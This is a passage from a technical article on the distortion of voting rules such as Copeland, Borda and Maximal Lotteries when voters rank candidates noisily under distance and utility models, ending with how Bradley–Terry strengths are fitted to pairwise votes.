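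Plackett–Luce voters would often rank another candidate between two clones. In the earlier example with A at distance 1 and two clones at distance 2, this happened 27% of the time. With 100 voters at this position, it is practically impossible that all of them would keep the clones together, but with five voters it would happen about one time in five. Perfect clones in a large electorate are therefore strong evidence against the model's assumption of independent errors, but only weak evidence in a small panel.

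## Why do Copeland and Borda hold up better?

Copeland and Borda use only pairwise contests, so having many other candidates can't dilute the best candidate's support as it does under Random Dictator or Plurality Veto. Extra candidates still affect Borda, because each adds a contest to every candidate's total, but noise limits the harm they do.

### Copeland: one intermediate candidate at most

If there are no pairwise ties, a Copeland winner either beats the best candidate B head to head or beats some candidate who beats B. This follows from counting wins alone, so it holds even when the ballots are noisy.

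In a large election, the winner of a contest must have an expected share of at least half. The worst-case ratio for two candidates, Δ, therefore applies to each step:

cost(W) ≤ Δ × cost(Y) ≤ Δ² × cost(B)

At θ = 2, Δ is √2, so Goyal and Sarmasarkar obtain a distortion of at most 2 for Copeland with any number of candidates. At the same noise level, Random Dictator has a distortion of 2.2 with two candidates and a higher distortion with more. Under deterministic voting, Copeland does worse than Random Dictator, with a distortion of 5 compared with 3.

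Elections with more candidates need more voters, because each additional contest could be decided by luck, but the effect is small. With 10,000 voters and θ = 2, Goyal and Sarmasarkar's bound for finite elections is 2.51 for 10 candidates, 2.62 for 100 and 2.72 for 1,000.

### Why the square is too pessimistic

Without noise, Δ is 3 and Δ² is 9, but Copeland's distortion is only 5. The proof's bound is loose because it treats the two steps separately, which allows one electorate for W against Y and another for Y against B. For W's social cost to be three times Y's, half of the voters must be at Y. But for Y's social cost to be three times B's, half must be at B and the rest midway between B and Y, which leaves nobody at Y.

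The same conflict arises at θ = 2. In the cases where the two-candidate inequality is exact, W's total distance to the voters can be √2 times Y's only if every voter is either at Y or at distance 0.707 × d(W, Y) from it. Y's total distance can be √2 times B's only if no voter is at Y. Together, these conditions require all voters to be equally far from Y. The inequality for Y and B leaves three possible positions, at which a voter ranks Y above B with probability 0%, 15% or 85%, and voters equally far from Y would all be at the same one. The average probability would then be 0%, 15% or 85%, but the worst case needs exactly 50%, so Copeland's distortion at θ = 2 is below 2.

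The current version of Goyal and Sarmasarkar's paper replaces the two separate steps with one optimisation problem for all three candidates. The adversary chooses up to three groups of voters, the size of each group, and its distances to B, Y and W, to make cost(W)/cost(B) as large as possible. The distances must fit together in one metric space, and the expected vote share must be at least half for W against Y and for Y against B. Three groups are enough because the two-candidate problem needed two and this problem has one more vote constraint.

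Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove that the solution is an upper bound on Copeland's distortion and that elections with three candidates come arbitrarily close to it. They haven't solved the problem in closed form, and they leave recovering the value 5 in the noiseless limit to future work.

Examples can at least narrow the range. One uses a circular road of length 2.5, with distances measured the shorter way round and B at 0, Y at 1 and W at 2. At θ = 2, three groups of voters behave as follows.

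| Share of voters | Position | Distances to B, Y, W | Rank W above Y | Rank Y above B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35.7% | 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 80% | 0% |
| 40.8% | 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25, 1.25 | 4% | 90% |
| 23.5% | 1.7 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | 84% | 57% |

The contests between W and Y and between Y and B are tied in expectation, but a slightly larger third group of voters tips the first to W and the second to Y. B beats W with 69% of the vote, so each candidate has one win and Copeland may elect W on the tie-break. The voters' total distance to W is 1.54 times their total distance to B.

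With accurate voters, a similar construction gives a ratio of 5. The candidates are at distance 1 from each other, half of the voters are at B, and the other half are midway between B and Y. Voters at B break the tie between W and Y in favour of W, those at the midpoint break the tie between B and Y in favour of Y, and a few voters near W tip both contests. At θ = 2 this arrangement fails because voters at B choose between W and Y with equal probability, and W gets only 30% against Y. The adversary has to move W closer to B and put many more voters near W, and both changes lower the ratio.

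| θ | Δ | Δ², the upper bound for Copeland | Ratio on a circular road | Share of voters near W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.54 | 23% |
| 4 | 1.84 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 9% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 4% |
| No noise | 3 | 9 | 5 | close to 0% |

Copeland's distortion lies somewhere between the bound and the example in each row, and without noise it equals the example.

The same method covers other rules that rely on pairwise shares. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (Munagala and Wang, 2019) introduced the Weighted Uncovered rule and lowered the best known guarantee for accurate voters from 5 to 2 + √5, about 4.24. For each opponent B, the winner needs at least 38.2% of the votes against B, or at least 38.2% against some Y who gets at least 61.8% against B. The low threshold for direct contests becomes a weakness under noise. With two candidates and θ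 = 2, the rule can elect a candidate with 38.2% of the vote and 2.16 times the minimum cost, which is worse than Copeland's worst case.

### Borda: how fast the distortion grows

Under deterministic voting, Borda's distortion is 2m − 1, the same as Plurality's. Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove that in the distance model, Borda's distortion stays bounded as m grows if θ is at most 2, and grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ) if θ is greater than 2.

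| θ | Growth of Borda's distortion | Effect of 1,000 times as many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Stays bounded |
| 3 | m^(1/3) | About 10 times higher |
| 4 | m^(1/2) | About 32 times higher |
| 10 | m^(4/5) | About 250 times higher |
| No noise | m | About 1,000 times higher |

Their bad example for θ above 2 uses an equilateral triangle with sides of length t = m^(1/θ). B and almost all of the voters are at one corner. A small group of voters is at a second corner, and W is on the side between these two corners, at distance 1 from B. The other m − 2 candidates are at the third corner.

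With 1,000 candidates and θ = 3, t is 10. The election then goes like this:

- A voter at B's corner always ranks B first. W is ten times closer than the 998 distant candidates, but on average the voter still ranks about one of them above W by mistake. B therefore leads W by two points on this ballot, one from that mistake and one from the direct contest.
- A voter at the second corner is at distance 9 from W and 10 from everyone else. This voter ranks W above any given distant candidate with probability 58%, and B with probability 50%. Over 998 such contests, W gains about 78 points on B.

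One far voter cancels out 39 near ones, so W overtakes B once 2.5% of the voters are at the second corner. W's total distance from the voters is then 4.8 times B's. (Goyal and Sarmasarkar put about ten times as many voters there, which keeps their proof simple and still gives the right rate of growth.)

The distant candidates have no chance of winning. They help W only because each one gives the far voters another opportunity to show a slight preference for W over B, while the near voters rank both W and B above nearly all the distant candidates.

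If everyone voted accurately, the same layout would be far worse. A far voter would rank W above all 998 distant candidates and, with ties broken at random, B above half of them. W would gain 500 points on B from each far ballot, while B would gain only one point on W from each near ballot. Only 0.2% of the voters would need to be at the second corner for W to win, and the cost ratio would be 51. Noise helps B in two ways. Far voters can barely tell W from the distant candidates, and near voters sometimes put a distant candidate above W but never above B.

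### Why the threshold is at θ = 2

The adversary can choose how far away the distant corner is. For a general side length t, each near voter gives B a lead of about 1 + m/t^θ points, and each far voter gives W about θm/(4t). Dividing one by the other gives the share of far voters that W needs. Multiplying that share by t gives the average distance from the voters to B:

B's average distance ≈ (4/θ) × (t²/m + t^(2 − θ))

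W's average distance is larger by roughly 1, so the ratio becomes large only if B's average distance becomes small.

Suppose that the adversary doubles t. The near voters then make 2^θ times fewer mistakes about W, which removes most of B's extra lead. But each far voter now gives W only half as large a points advantage over B, so W needs twice as many far voters to make up each point, and each of them adds twice as much to B's cost. The cost added per point therefore rises by a factor of 4, while the extra lead shrinks by a factor of 2^θ. Increasing t lowers B's cost only if θ is above 2, and only until B's one point from the direct contest starts to dominate. The two terms in the formula are equal at t = m^(1/θ), where both are m^(2/θ − 1). The cost ratio is then of order m^(1 − 2/θ).

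A bounded distortion can still be large, and Goyal and Sarmasarkar give no number for it. Suppose θ = 2 and the candidates are on a line, with B at 0, W at 1 and all the others at 4. If 16% of the voters are at 2 and the rest are at 0, B and W have nearly equal Borda scores when there are very many candidates, but W's total distance from the voters is 3.05 times B's. With just enough voters at 2 for W to win, the ratio is 1.5 for 10 candidates and 2.7 for 100. So with many candidates, Borda has a higher distortion than Copeland even at the noise level that suits it.

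### Why Borda can't do worse than that

The upper bound is the harder half of the result because it must hold for every arrangement of voters and candidates, not just triangles. The distance between B and W can be set to 1. If W's total distance from the voters is R times B's, where R is far larger than m^(1 − 2/θ) or, for θ up to 2, larger than any constant, the proof shows that another candidate outscores W.

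1. No voter loses more than 1 if W wins instead of B. The average distance from the voters to B is therefore at most 1/(R − 1), and nearly everyone is very close to B.
2. Consider the candidates within distance 1/2 of B. Among them, pick the one with the most expected votes from the near voters in contests within this group, and call this candidate the champion. B itself may not qualify, since the voters could be slightly closer to one of its neighbours. The champion gets at least half of these votes, because that is the average, and must also be very close to B.
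3. W does much worse against the same group. Near voters are about twice as far from W as from any of these candidates, or more, so they rank W higher less than a third of the time. The champion also gains on W in contests with candidates at moderate distances, and gets almost one full point per voter from the direct contest with W.
4. That leaves candidates at a large distance z, like those in the triangle. Near voters' mistakes give the champion an advantage of order z^(−θ) per voter. For θ above 2, far voters can give W at most an advantage of order z^(−2)/R. Even at the z that suits W best, the net gain for W from one distant candidate is much smaller than 1/m, so all of them together can't make up for the point from the direct contest. For θ up to 2, the champion comes out ahead at every large z.
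5. W's expected score is therefore lower than the champion's by at least a fixed amount per voter. As the number of voters grows, the probability that luck closes this gap goes to zero.

The published proof has a gap in step 2 when θ is above 2. It counts voters as near if they are within about 1/√R of B, so it can only place the champion within about 2/√R of B. Step 4 needs a distance of order 1/R, and the weaker bound proves only the square of the stated growth rate. Counting voters as near if they are within a large fixed multiple of 1/R closes the gap. This still includes all but a small share of the electorate, and the other steps still hold.

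Goyal and Sarmasarkar state the theorem for Plackett–Luce rankings, but their argument uses only pairwise probabilities and the independence of voters' errors. The theorem therefore holds whether or not voters keep clones together on their ballots, a distinction that mattered a great deal for Random Dictator and Plurality Veto.

### Borda against the top-choice rules

Plurality Veto's distortion grows at least as fast as m^(1/(1 + θ)). Borda's grows more slowly than that if

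1 − 2/θ < 1/(1 + θ)

Multiplying out gives θ² − 2θ − 2 < 0, which holds for positive θ below 1 + √3, or about 2.73. At θ = 2.5, Borda's distortion grows like m^0.2, while Plurality Veto's grows at least as fast as m^0.29.

Above θ = 2.73, the comparison between Borda and Plurality Veto is open because Plurality Veto has no matching upper bound. Random Dictator's distortion grows exactly like m^(1/θ), so Borda's grows more slowly below θ = 3 and faster above it. At θ = 10, Borda's distortion grows like m^0.8 and Random Dictator's like m^0.1.

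Borda's advantage therefore depends on voters being fairly noisy, while Copeland's guarantee is independent of m for every θ. This difference comes partly from measuring by distance, since Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for both rules when measuring by utilities.

### Is there a better rule than Copeland?

Goyal and Sarmasarkar list as open the question of which rule has the lowest distortion in the distance model. At θ = 2, Copeland has distortion at most 2, and no deterministic rule that meets their mild conditions on two-candidate elections can have distortion below √2.

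Copeland can probably be improved on, since it ignores margins. On the circular road, it can elect W when W loses to B by 69% to 31% and B loses to Y by almost nothing. In this model a lopsided result is evidence of strong preferences, so the margins are a good reason to reject W. One possibility is Lin and Wang's rule, which uses exact vote shares and compares candidates through chains of any length. Its guarantee, 3.83 for accurate voters, does not get worse as the chains get longer. Goyal and Sarmasarkar expect their technique to suit such rules because it works directly with expected pairwise shares.

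## What changes when voters have utilities instead of distances?

The results so far rely heavily on the triangle inequality, which restricts how voters can disagree. If one voter is close to both X and Y, a second voter who is close to X can't be far from Y. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider this a drawback of the distance model, because real preferences need not follow this pattern. One voter may like X and Y for their tax plans, while another likes X for a different reason and can't stand Y.

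The utility model drops the geometry. Each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and any combination of utilities is possible. A candidate with utility u has strength e^(βu), where β is a positive number called the inverse temperature, and voters fill their rankings from the top down as before. For two candidates this gives

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Distortion is now the largest possible value of

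(average utility of the best candidate) / (expected average utility of the winner)

in the large-election limit. A value of 1 is still perfect, and a value of 5 means that voters may get only a fifth of the utility that the best candidate would have given them.

Because utilities range from 0 to 1, β determines the odds that a voter ranks a perfect candidate (utility 1) above a worthless one (utility 0). These odds are e^β to 1. At β = 5 they are 148 to 1, so the voter puts the two in the wrong order on about 0.7% of ballots.

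### Differences instead of ratios

Both β and θ measure how accurate voters are, but no general formula converts one into the other. With the simplest link between the two models, u = 1 − d/20, a candidate at distance 0 has utility 1 and a candidate at distance 20 has utility 0. At θ = 2, a voter at distances 1 and 2 from two candidates ranks the nearer one higher with probability 80%, and so does a voter at distances 10 and 20. Their utility gaps are 0.05 and 0.5, so to give the same 80%, the utility model needs a β of 27.7 for the first voter and 2.77 for the second.

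Setting u = −ln d and β = θ would reproduce every probability in the distance model. But −ln d has no upper or lower limit, so it doesn't fit between 0 and 1. The substitution also changes the goal, because the candidate with the lowest total distance may not have the highest average of −ln d. The bounds for one model therefore don't carry over to the other.

### Copeland and Borda without noise

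Early work on utilities assumed deterministic voting, usually with each voter's utilities adding up to 1. Without some such condition, a rule that doesn't use a lottery could lose nearly all the achievable total utility even with two candidates, because the winner's supporters might all have utilities close to zero.

With this condition, Plurality's distortion is at most m². At least 1/m of the voters rank the Plurality winner first, and each of them gets a utility of at least 1/m from their favourite, so the winner's average utility is at least 1/m². Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia showed in 2011 that no deterministic rule's distortion grows more slowly than order m². Random Dictator's distortion grows like m^(3/2), and no lottery can do better than order √m.

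Copeland and Borda have no finite bound. For example, three equally large camps might each value their own candidate at 1 and everyone else at 0, while all voters rank a fourth candidate, W, second. W then beats each of the others by two thirds to one third, so Copeland elects W. W also gets two Borda points from every voter, while each rival averages at most 5/3, so Borda elects W too. Every voter values W at 0, whereas Plurality would have elected a candidate whom a third of the voters value at 1.

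This ranking of rules is even stranger than the one in the distance model, and it depends on all the indifferent voters breaking their ties in favour of W. In the noisy model they break ties by coin flip, and at β = 5, W gets only 34% against each of the other three.

### How accurate votes can elect the worse candidate

Noise also matters when voters aren't indifferent. Suppose 60% of voters have utility 0.1 for A and 0 for B, and the other 40% have utility 0 for A and 1 for B. A's average utility is 0.06 and B's is 0.4, so electing B gives voters about 6.7 times as much utility on average as electing A.

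At β = 5, A's supporters rank A higher only 62% of the time, while B's supporters almost always rank B higher, so A gets about 38% of the vote and B wins. At β = 50, both groups almost always rank their own candidate higher, so A gets about 60% and wins. The winner changes from B to A at a β of about 16.

Comparing how much each kind of voter affects the expected result shows why. B's supporters have ten times as much at stake as A's. At β = 5, each of them gives B an expected lead of 0.99 votes, while each of A's supporters gives A a lead of 0.24, so B's supporters have about four times the influence. At β = 50, the two leads are practically equal, so intensity no longer matters. With β close to 0, B's supporters would have about ten times the influence, which is the correct proportion.

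More accurate voting therefore makes the worst case worse, because many voters with weak preferences can outvote a smaller number with strong ones. The same thing happens at high θ in the distance model, but the triangle inequality limits the loss to a factor of 3. The utility model has no similar limit on how weak the preferences of A's supporters can be, so the guarantee worsens without bound as β increases.

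This result concerns guarantees, and for many electorates less noise is harmless or helpful. Where it does hurt, the effect can be small. In simulations based on people's ratings, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) found that one method's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.059 at β = 4 and 1.069 without noise.

### Two straight lines

Gölz and colleagues found the exact size of the worst case for two candidates. If vote shares were a linear function of utilities, a large election would show which candidate has the higher average utility. The logistic curve isn't linear, but we can bound it between two straight lines.

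Consider a voter whose utility gap between A and B is positive, and look at how far the probability of ranking A higher exceeds 1/2. The curve starts out steep and flattens as the gap grows. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4, and above the straight line that joins its values at gaps of 0 and 1. The slope of that second line is

c = (1/2) × (1 − e^(−β)) / (1 + e^(−β))

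At β = 5, the two slopes are 1.25 and 0.49. For negative gaps the picture is the same upside down. In both cases,

P(A above B) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × u_A − c × u_B

The tangent gives (β/4)(u_A − u_B) if the voter prefers A, and the other line gives c(u_A − u_B) if the voter prefers B. Since c is smaller than β/4, both are at most (β/4)u_A − c·u_B.

Now average over all voters. The left-hand side becomes A's expected vote share minus 1/2, and the right-hand side contains only the two average utilities. If A gets at least half of the vote, the right-hand side can't be negative, so B's average utility is at most β/(4c) times A's. Written out, this factor is

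L = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For large β, L is very close to β/2. At β = 5 it is 2.53.

An election gets close to this bound if every voter has a gap of either almost 0 or exactly 1, where the lines touch the curve. At β = 5, suppose 19.8% of voters value B at 1 and A at 0, and the rest value A at 0.1 and B at 0. A wins with just over 50% of the vote, but B's average utility is 2.47 times A's. Replacing 0.1 with smaller numbers and adjusting the group sizes raises the ratio toward 2.53.

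### Maximal Lotteries

With more than two candidates, a rule called Maximal Lotteries achieves the same factor L. It picks the winner at random, using probabilities from a two-player game. Each player secretly names a candidate, and the player whose candidate wins the head-to-head contest receives the margin of victory from the other. The rule elects each candidate with the probability that an optimal player would name them.

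If there is a Condorcet winner, an optimal player always names that candidate. In a cycle, the player has to randomize. When A beats B by 10 points, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 30, the player names A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6.

The proof adds one step to the two-candidate case. Both players have the same options, so an optimal player at least breaks even against any opponent, including one who always names the best candidate B. On average, then, a candidate drawn from the lottery gets at least half of the vote against B. Since the inequality with the two lines is linear in utilities, it also applies to the lottery, and B's average utility is at most L times the lottery's.

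Gölz and colleagues also proved that L is unavoidable for a large class of rules. Their example has one special candidate and many ordinary ones. At β = 5, about 20% of voters value the special candidate at 1 and the others at 0, while about 80% value it at 0 and the others at 0.1. With the right group sizes, every pairwise contest is an exact tie, so the vote totals don't distinguish the special candidate from the others, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times theirs.

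If each voter compares only one pair, no rule can find the special candidate except by luck. With full rankings and 100 ordinary candidates, the special one gets 12% of first places and each of the others gets less than 1%, so Plurality would elect the right candidate. To extend the bound to rankings, Gölz and colleagues therefore require that the rule elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every other candidate head to head, with probability at most 1/m. The special candidate becomes a Condorcet loser if the ordinary ones are worth very slightly more to the majority.

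Copeland, Borda and Maximal Lotteries all satisfy the condition, but Plurality and Random Dictator don't. Whether some other rule that violates the condition could guarantee less than L is still open. Such a rule would sometimes elect a candidate who loses every pairwise contest, which many people would consider a defect whatever the average utilities are.

Asking each voter the same question repeatedly would remove the obstacle. A single answer from each of many voters reveals only an average over a curve, as Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain, and this average can favour the candidate with the lower average utility. If a voter compares A and B d times with independent errors and chooses A in w of them, one of their methods estimates the voter's utility gap as

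(H_w − H_(d−w)) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0

At β = 5, the estimate is 0.15 for seven choices out of ten and 0.59 for ten out of ten, for which inverting the logistic formula directly would give infinity. The estimate's average error shrinks exponentially with d. To rank all candidates correctly, it is enough for d to grow like the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference between two candidates' average utilities. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do this with d of a smaller order of magnitude.

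However, the constants can be large. At β = 5, even 100 repetitions underestimate a gap of 1 by about 0.08 on average, because voters with such strong preferences rarely make the mistakes needed to measure how strong those preferences are. People's errors also aren't independent if they remember their earlier answers.

### Copeland and Borda have the same bound

Deterministic rules can come within a factor of 2 of Maximal Lotteries. Alipour and Goyal proved that both Copeland and Borda have a distortion of at most 2L, or 5.07 at β = 5, for any number of candidates.

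For Copeland, the difficult case is again when the winner W beats some candidate Y who beats B. The average utilities of W, Y and B are w, y and b, and z is the vote share that a candidate worthless to every voter would get against Y.

1. W's utility adds at most (β/4) × w to this share, by the tangent. W gets at least half of the vote against Y, so z is at least 1/2 − (β/4) × w.
2. B's utility adds at least c × (b − y), by the other line. B gets at most half of the vote against Y, so z is at most 1/2 − c × (b − y).
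3. Together these give b − y ≤ L × w. The two-candidate bound gives y ≤ L × w, because W beats Y. Adding the two inequalities gives b ≤ 2L × w.

The proof for Borda replaces Y with the average of all the other candidates. This works because a Borda winner must score at least as high as both B and the average candidate. Borda and Copeland therefore have the same guarantee, even though Copeland does clearly better than Borda in the distance model when θ is large.

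For β below about 3.8, a cruder argument gives a tighter bound. Applying the two-candidate bound once from W to Y and once from Y to B limits Copeland's distortion to L², which is less than 2L when L is below 2. Gölz and colleagues had already proved the L² bound for Borda. The last column of the table uses the smaller of the two bounds, along with the worst known examples.

| β | Chance of ranking a worthless candidate above a perfect one | Maximal Lotteries (L) | Copeland and Borda |
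|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 5.07 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.0 to 10.0 |
| 50 | practically 0 | 25 | 47 to 50 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest choosing a realistic row by how often a voter would rank a worthless candidate above a perfect one. If this happens 1% of the time, β is 4.60 and L is 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

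The lower figures come from a formula that Gölz and colleagues derived for Borda. The same three groups of voters produce the same losses under Copeland, and Alipour and Goyal use them to show that its distortion approaches β when β is large. At β = 50, for example:

| Share of voters | Utility of B | Utility of Y | Utility of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6% | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 19.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
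| 61.2% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

W beats Y and Y beats B, each by less than a percentage point, while B beats W with 62% of the vote. Each candidate has one win, so Copeland's rule ties all three and may elect W on the tie-break, even though B's average utility is 46 times W's.

Copeland ignores the useful information in B's large margin over W, but using margins doesn't fully solve the problem. Alipour and Goyal consider every deterministic rule that depends only on pairwise margins rounded to some fixed precision, however fine. They adjust the three groups so that all three contests in the cycle have the same small margin. After rounding, the candidates look interchangeable, so we can relabel them so that the rule elects the worst one. For large β, every such rule loses a factor of at least about 5β/8, compared with β/2 for Maximal Lotteries.

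Maximal Lotteries does better in this example because it randomizes. It picks each candidate with probability 1/3, and its expected average utility is more than half of B's. The bound of 5β/8 doesn't cover rules that use exact margins, and the best distortion for deterministic rules is unknown.

### Rules based on first and last places

Rules that use only first choices, or only first choices and vetoes, have much weaker guarantees. These bounds are from Alipour and Goyal, and the lower bound for Plurality omits small constants.

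| Rule | Distortion is at most | Distortion is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | the smaller of e^(2β)/β and m × e^β / (ln(m − 1) + 2) + 1 | about half of e^β or of m, whichever is smaller |
| Random Dictator | m × e^β | about m, for large β |
| Plurality Veto | no known bound | (β × ln m)/6, for large m and a wide range of β |

Plurality's problem is still vote splitting. Suppose a few voters value W at 1 and every other candidate at 0, while the rest value W at 0 and every other candidate at 1. At β = 5 with 100 candidates, W wins with the support of only 1.7% of voters, and the loss is a factor of 59. But the loss can't grow without limit as more candidates enter, as it can in the distance model, where voters located exactly at W always rank W first. Here, W's supporters rank W above any one rival with odds of 148 to 1, so with thousands of rivals they usually vote for somebody else.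 In this example the factor stays below e^β, or 148, however many candidates there are.

For Random Dictator, Alipour and Goyal construct an example in which all voters have the same second choice, B, and value B almost as much as their favourite. Their favourites are divided evenly among the other candidates. When votes are accurate, Random Dictator almost never picks B and usually picks a candidate whom hardly any voters value.

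A simpler electorate shows that Random Dictator can lose a factor of almost m at every β. Suppose all voters value B at 0.001 and every other candidate at 0. Unless β is huge, this gap is so small that first choices are nearly random, and B wins with probability only slightly above 1/m. The loss is therefore close to a factor of m, although no voter loses more than 0.001 in absolute terms.

Alipour and Goyal recognise a limitation of the utility model, which is that voters respond to differences in utility but distortion is a ratio. If every voter's utilities for B and A are 0.1 and 0, electing A gives an infinite ratio. If they are 1 and 0.9, the ratio is 1.11, although the voters behave in the same way. The ratio therefore depends on what counts as zero utility, which ballots can't reveal. The distance model avoids this mismatch because it is scale-free.

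Plurality Veto fails because a last-place ranking takes a full point from a candidate even if the voter only slightly prefers the others. Suppose β = 10 and there are 400 candidates. Half of the voters value B at 0 and everyone else at 0.033. The other half value B at 0.5, six rivals at 1 and the remaining rivals at 0, with the six varying from voter to voter. B's average utility is about ten times that of any rival. But voters in the second half usually put one of their six favourites first, so B gets only 0.15% of all first places. The first half alone ranks B last on 0.6% of all ballots, four times B's share of first places, so the vetoes eliminate B.

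The bound grows only with the logarithm of m, so this weakness matters less than Plurality's. At β = 10, the bound exceeds the guarantee for Copeland and Borda only when there are more than about 400 candidates. The same lower bound holds for Pruned Plurality Veto, which first removes candidates with very few first-place votes. When voters are accurate, that rule has the best order of growth among deterministic rules in both the distance and utility frameworks.

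### Very noisy votes need very many voters

As β approaches 0, votes become almost uniformly random, and L and L² both approach 1. Maximal Lotteries, Copeland and Borda therefore become almost perfect.

This is less paradoxical than it sounds. When β is small, the logistic curve is almost a straight line over the whole range of utilities, so A's expected vote share against B is approximately

1/2 + (β/4) × (average utility of A − average utility of B)

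The candidate with the higher average utility has a tiny expected lead, which is enough to decide the result in a large enough election. Gölz and colleagues relate this to Caragiannis and Procaccia's observation that vote totals are unbiased estimates of total utility if each voter votes for one candidate, choosing each candidate with probability equal to the voter's utility for that candidate.

In the distance model, by contrast, distortion grows without limit as θ approaches 0. The example that shows this relies on a few voters at W who never make mistakes. The utility model has no such voters, because the odds that a voter ranks the preferred candidate higher never exceed e^β to 1. At β = 0.1, even a voter who finds W perfect and B worthless ranks W above B only 52.5% of the time. As β falls, all votes become noisier together, and strong preferences keep their proper weight relative to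 weak ones.

But when β is small, the number of voters has to be very large. Suppose that everyone values B at 1 and A at 0, and β is 0.01. B's expected share of the vote is 50.25%. With 1,000 voters, B wins only about 56% of the time, so B's value is almost 1.8 times the expected value of the winner. With a million voters, B is practically certain to win. The required number of voters grows like 1/β², which matches the error term in Gölz and colleagues' bound for finite elections.

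For any fixed number of voters and any β, the guarantee also fails for some electorates. If all voters value B at a tiny amount and every other candidate at 0, a rule that treats all candidates alike elects B with probability close to 1/m, and the loss approaches a factor of m. The definition of distortion avoids this by letting the number of voters go to infinity for each set of utilities before taking the worst set. Goyal and Sarmasarkar's bounds for finitely many voters in the distance model don't require taking the limit first. For utilities, Gölz and colleagues' bounds for finitely many voters instead subtract a fixed amount from the guaranteed average utility, so they guarantee very little when even the best candidate gives voters almost no utility.

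## What does one Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's votes recover?

People who use the model on real data usually have the votes and want to estimate the strengths. Most estimate a single strength per candidate for the whole electorate, as Zermelo did for his chess players. This works if voters disagree only because they make errors. If voters also have different tastes, the fit still produces a ranking, but the candidate with the highest average utility may not come first.

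### One true order

Suppose first that all voters share the same strengths. Let w_ij be the number of times voters rank i above j, and let n_ij = w_ij + w_ji be the number of times they compare the two. The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to all the observed votes together, and its logarithm is

Σ w_ij × ln(s_i / (s_i + s_j))

over all ordered pairs. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of strengths that makes this sum as large as possible. Multiplying every strength by the same number changes nothing, so the scale is arbitrary. The fit also can't separate β from the utilities, since a utility gap of 0.2 at β = 5 produces the same votes as a gap of 0.1 at β = 10.

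The likelihood doesn't always have a unique, finite maximum. Fang and colleagues cite a condition for one that Lester Ford proved in 1957: however the candidates are divided into two groups, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other. A candidate who wins every comparison violates this condition, because raising that candidate's estimated strength always makes the votes more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. The method therefore fails when voters agree perfectly, since it uses their mistakes to measure how far apart the candidates are. A common repair is to add a few fictitious votes.

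At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each s_i is zero, which gives

wins of i = Σ n_ij × s_i / (s_i + s_j)

with the sum over i's opponents j. The fitted model therefore predicts exactly as many wins for each candidate as the candidate really had. The strengths appear on both sides of the equation, so Zermelo solved it by repeated substitution:

new s_i = (wins of i) / Σ n_ij / (s_i + s_j)

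Hunter's *MM algorithms for generalized Bradley-Terry models* (2004) placed this algorithm in a larger family and gave simple conditions under which the methods in it converge to the unique maximum. The log-likelihood is hard to maximise directly because the term −ln(s_i + s_j) combines two candidates' strengths. The algorithm replaces this term with its tangent at the current strengths, which splits the function into a separate piece for each candidate. Maximising each piece gives the update above. The tangent lies below the curve and touches it at the current strengths, so each update raises the log-likelihood by at least as much as it raises the simpler function. Mark Newman's *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) points out that for the basic model this is exactly Zermelo's algorithm.

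The nine-voter election from the first section can serve as a test. If every pair on every ballot counts as a vote, B has 11 wins and A and C have 8 each. If all strengths start at 1, A and C stay equal, and the ratio of B's strength to theirs changes as follows.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_B / s_A | 1 | 1.375 | 1.504 | 1.548 | 1.563 | 11/7 ≈ 1.571 |

The fitted model gives B 61% of the vote against either rival, or 5.5 votes out of nine. B received 5 votes against A and 6 against C, so the model matches B's total of 11 votes but not the count in either contest.

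Newman proposed a different rearrangement of the same equation that usually converges much faster. In this example it reaches 11/7 in a single step if B is updated first. Fang and colleagues warn that the candidates should be updated one at a time, since updating them all at once can make the method diverge.

### Fitting as a voting rule

Estimating strengths and electing the strongest candidate is a voting rule, and the idea behind it predates the model. In the 1780s, Condorcet treated votes as imperfect judgements about which ranking is correct, and assumed that every voter gets each pair right with the same probability, above one half. Peyton Young worked out the consequences two centuries later. If voters get a pair wrong with probability p, a ranking that contradicts k of the pairwise votes has a likelihood proportional to (p/(1 − p))^k. The most probable ranking is therefore the one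 that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes, which is the ranking chosen by Kemeny's rule.

The most probable winner is the candidate with the highest total likelihood across all rankings that put them first. When p is close to one half, the likelihood of a ranking falls almost linearly with the number of votes it contradicts. Only the pairwise votes involving a candidate then make a difference to that candidate's total, so the most probable winner is the Borda winner.

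Different assumptions about the noise can produce different rankings from the same nine ballots.

| Assumed noise | Most likely order |
|---|---|
| Every pair equally hard to judge | B, C, A |
| Bradley–Terry, each pairwise vote taken separately | B, then A and C tied |
| Plackett–Luce, whole ballots | B, C, A, with strengths of 49, 28 and 23 |

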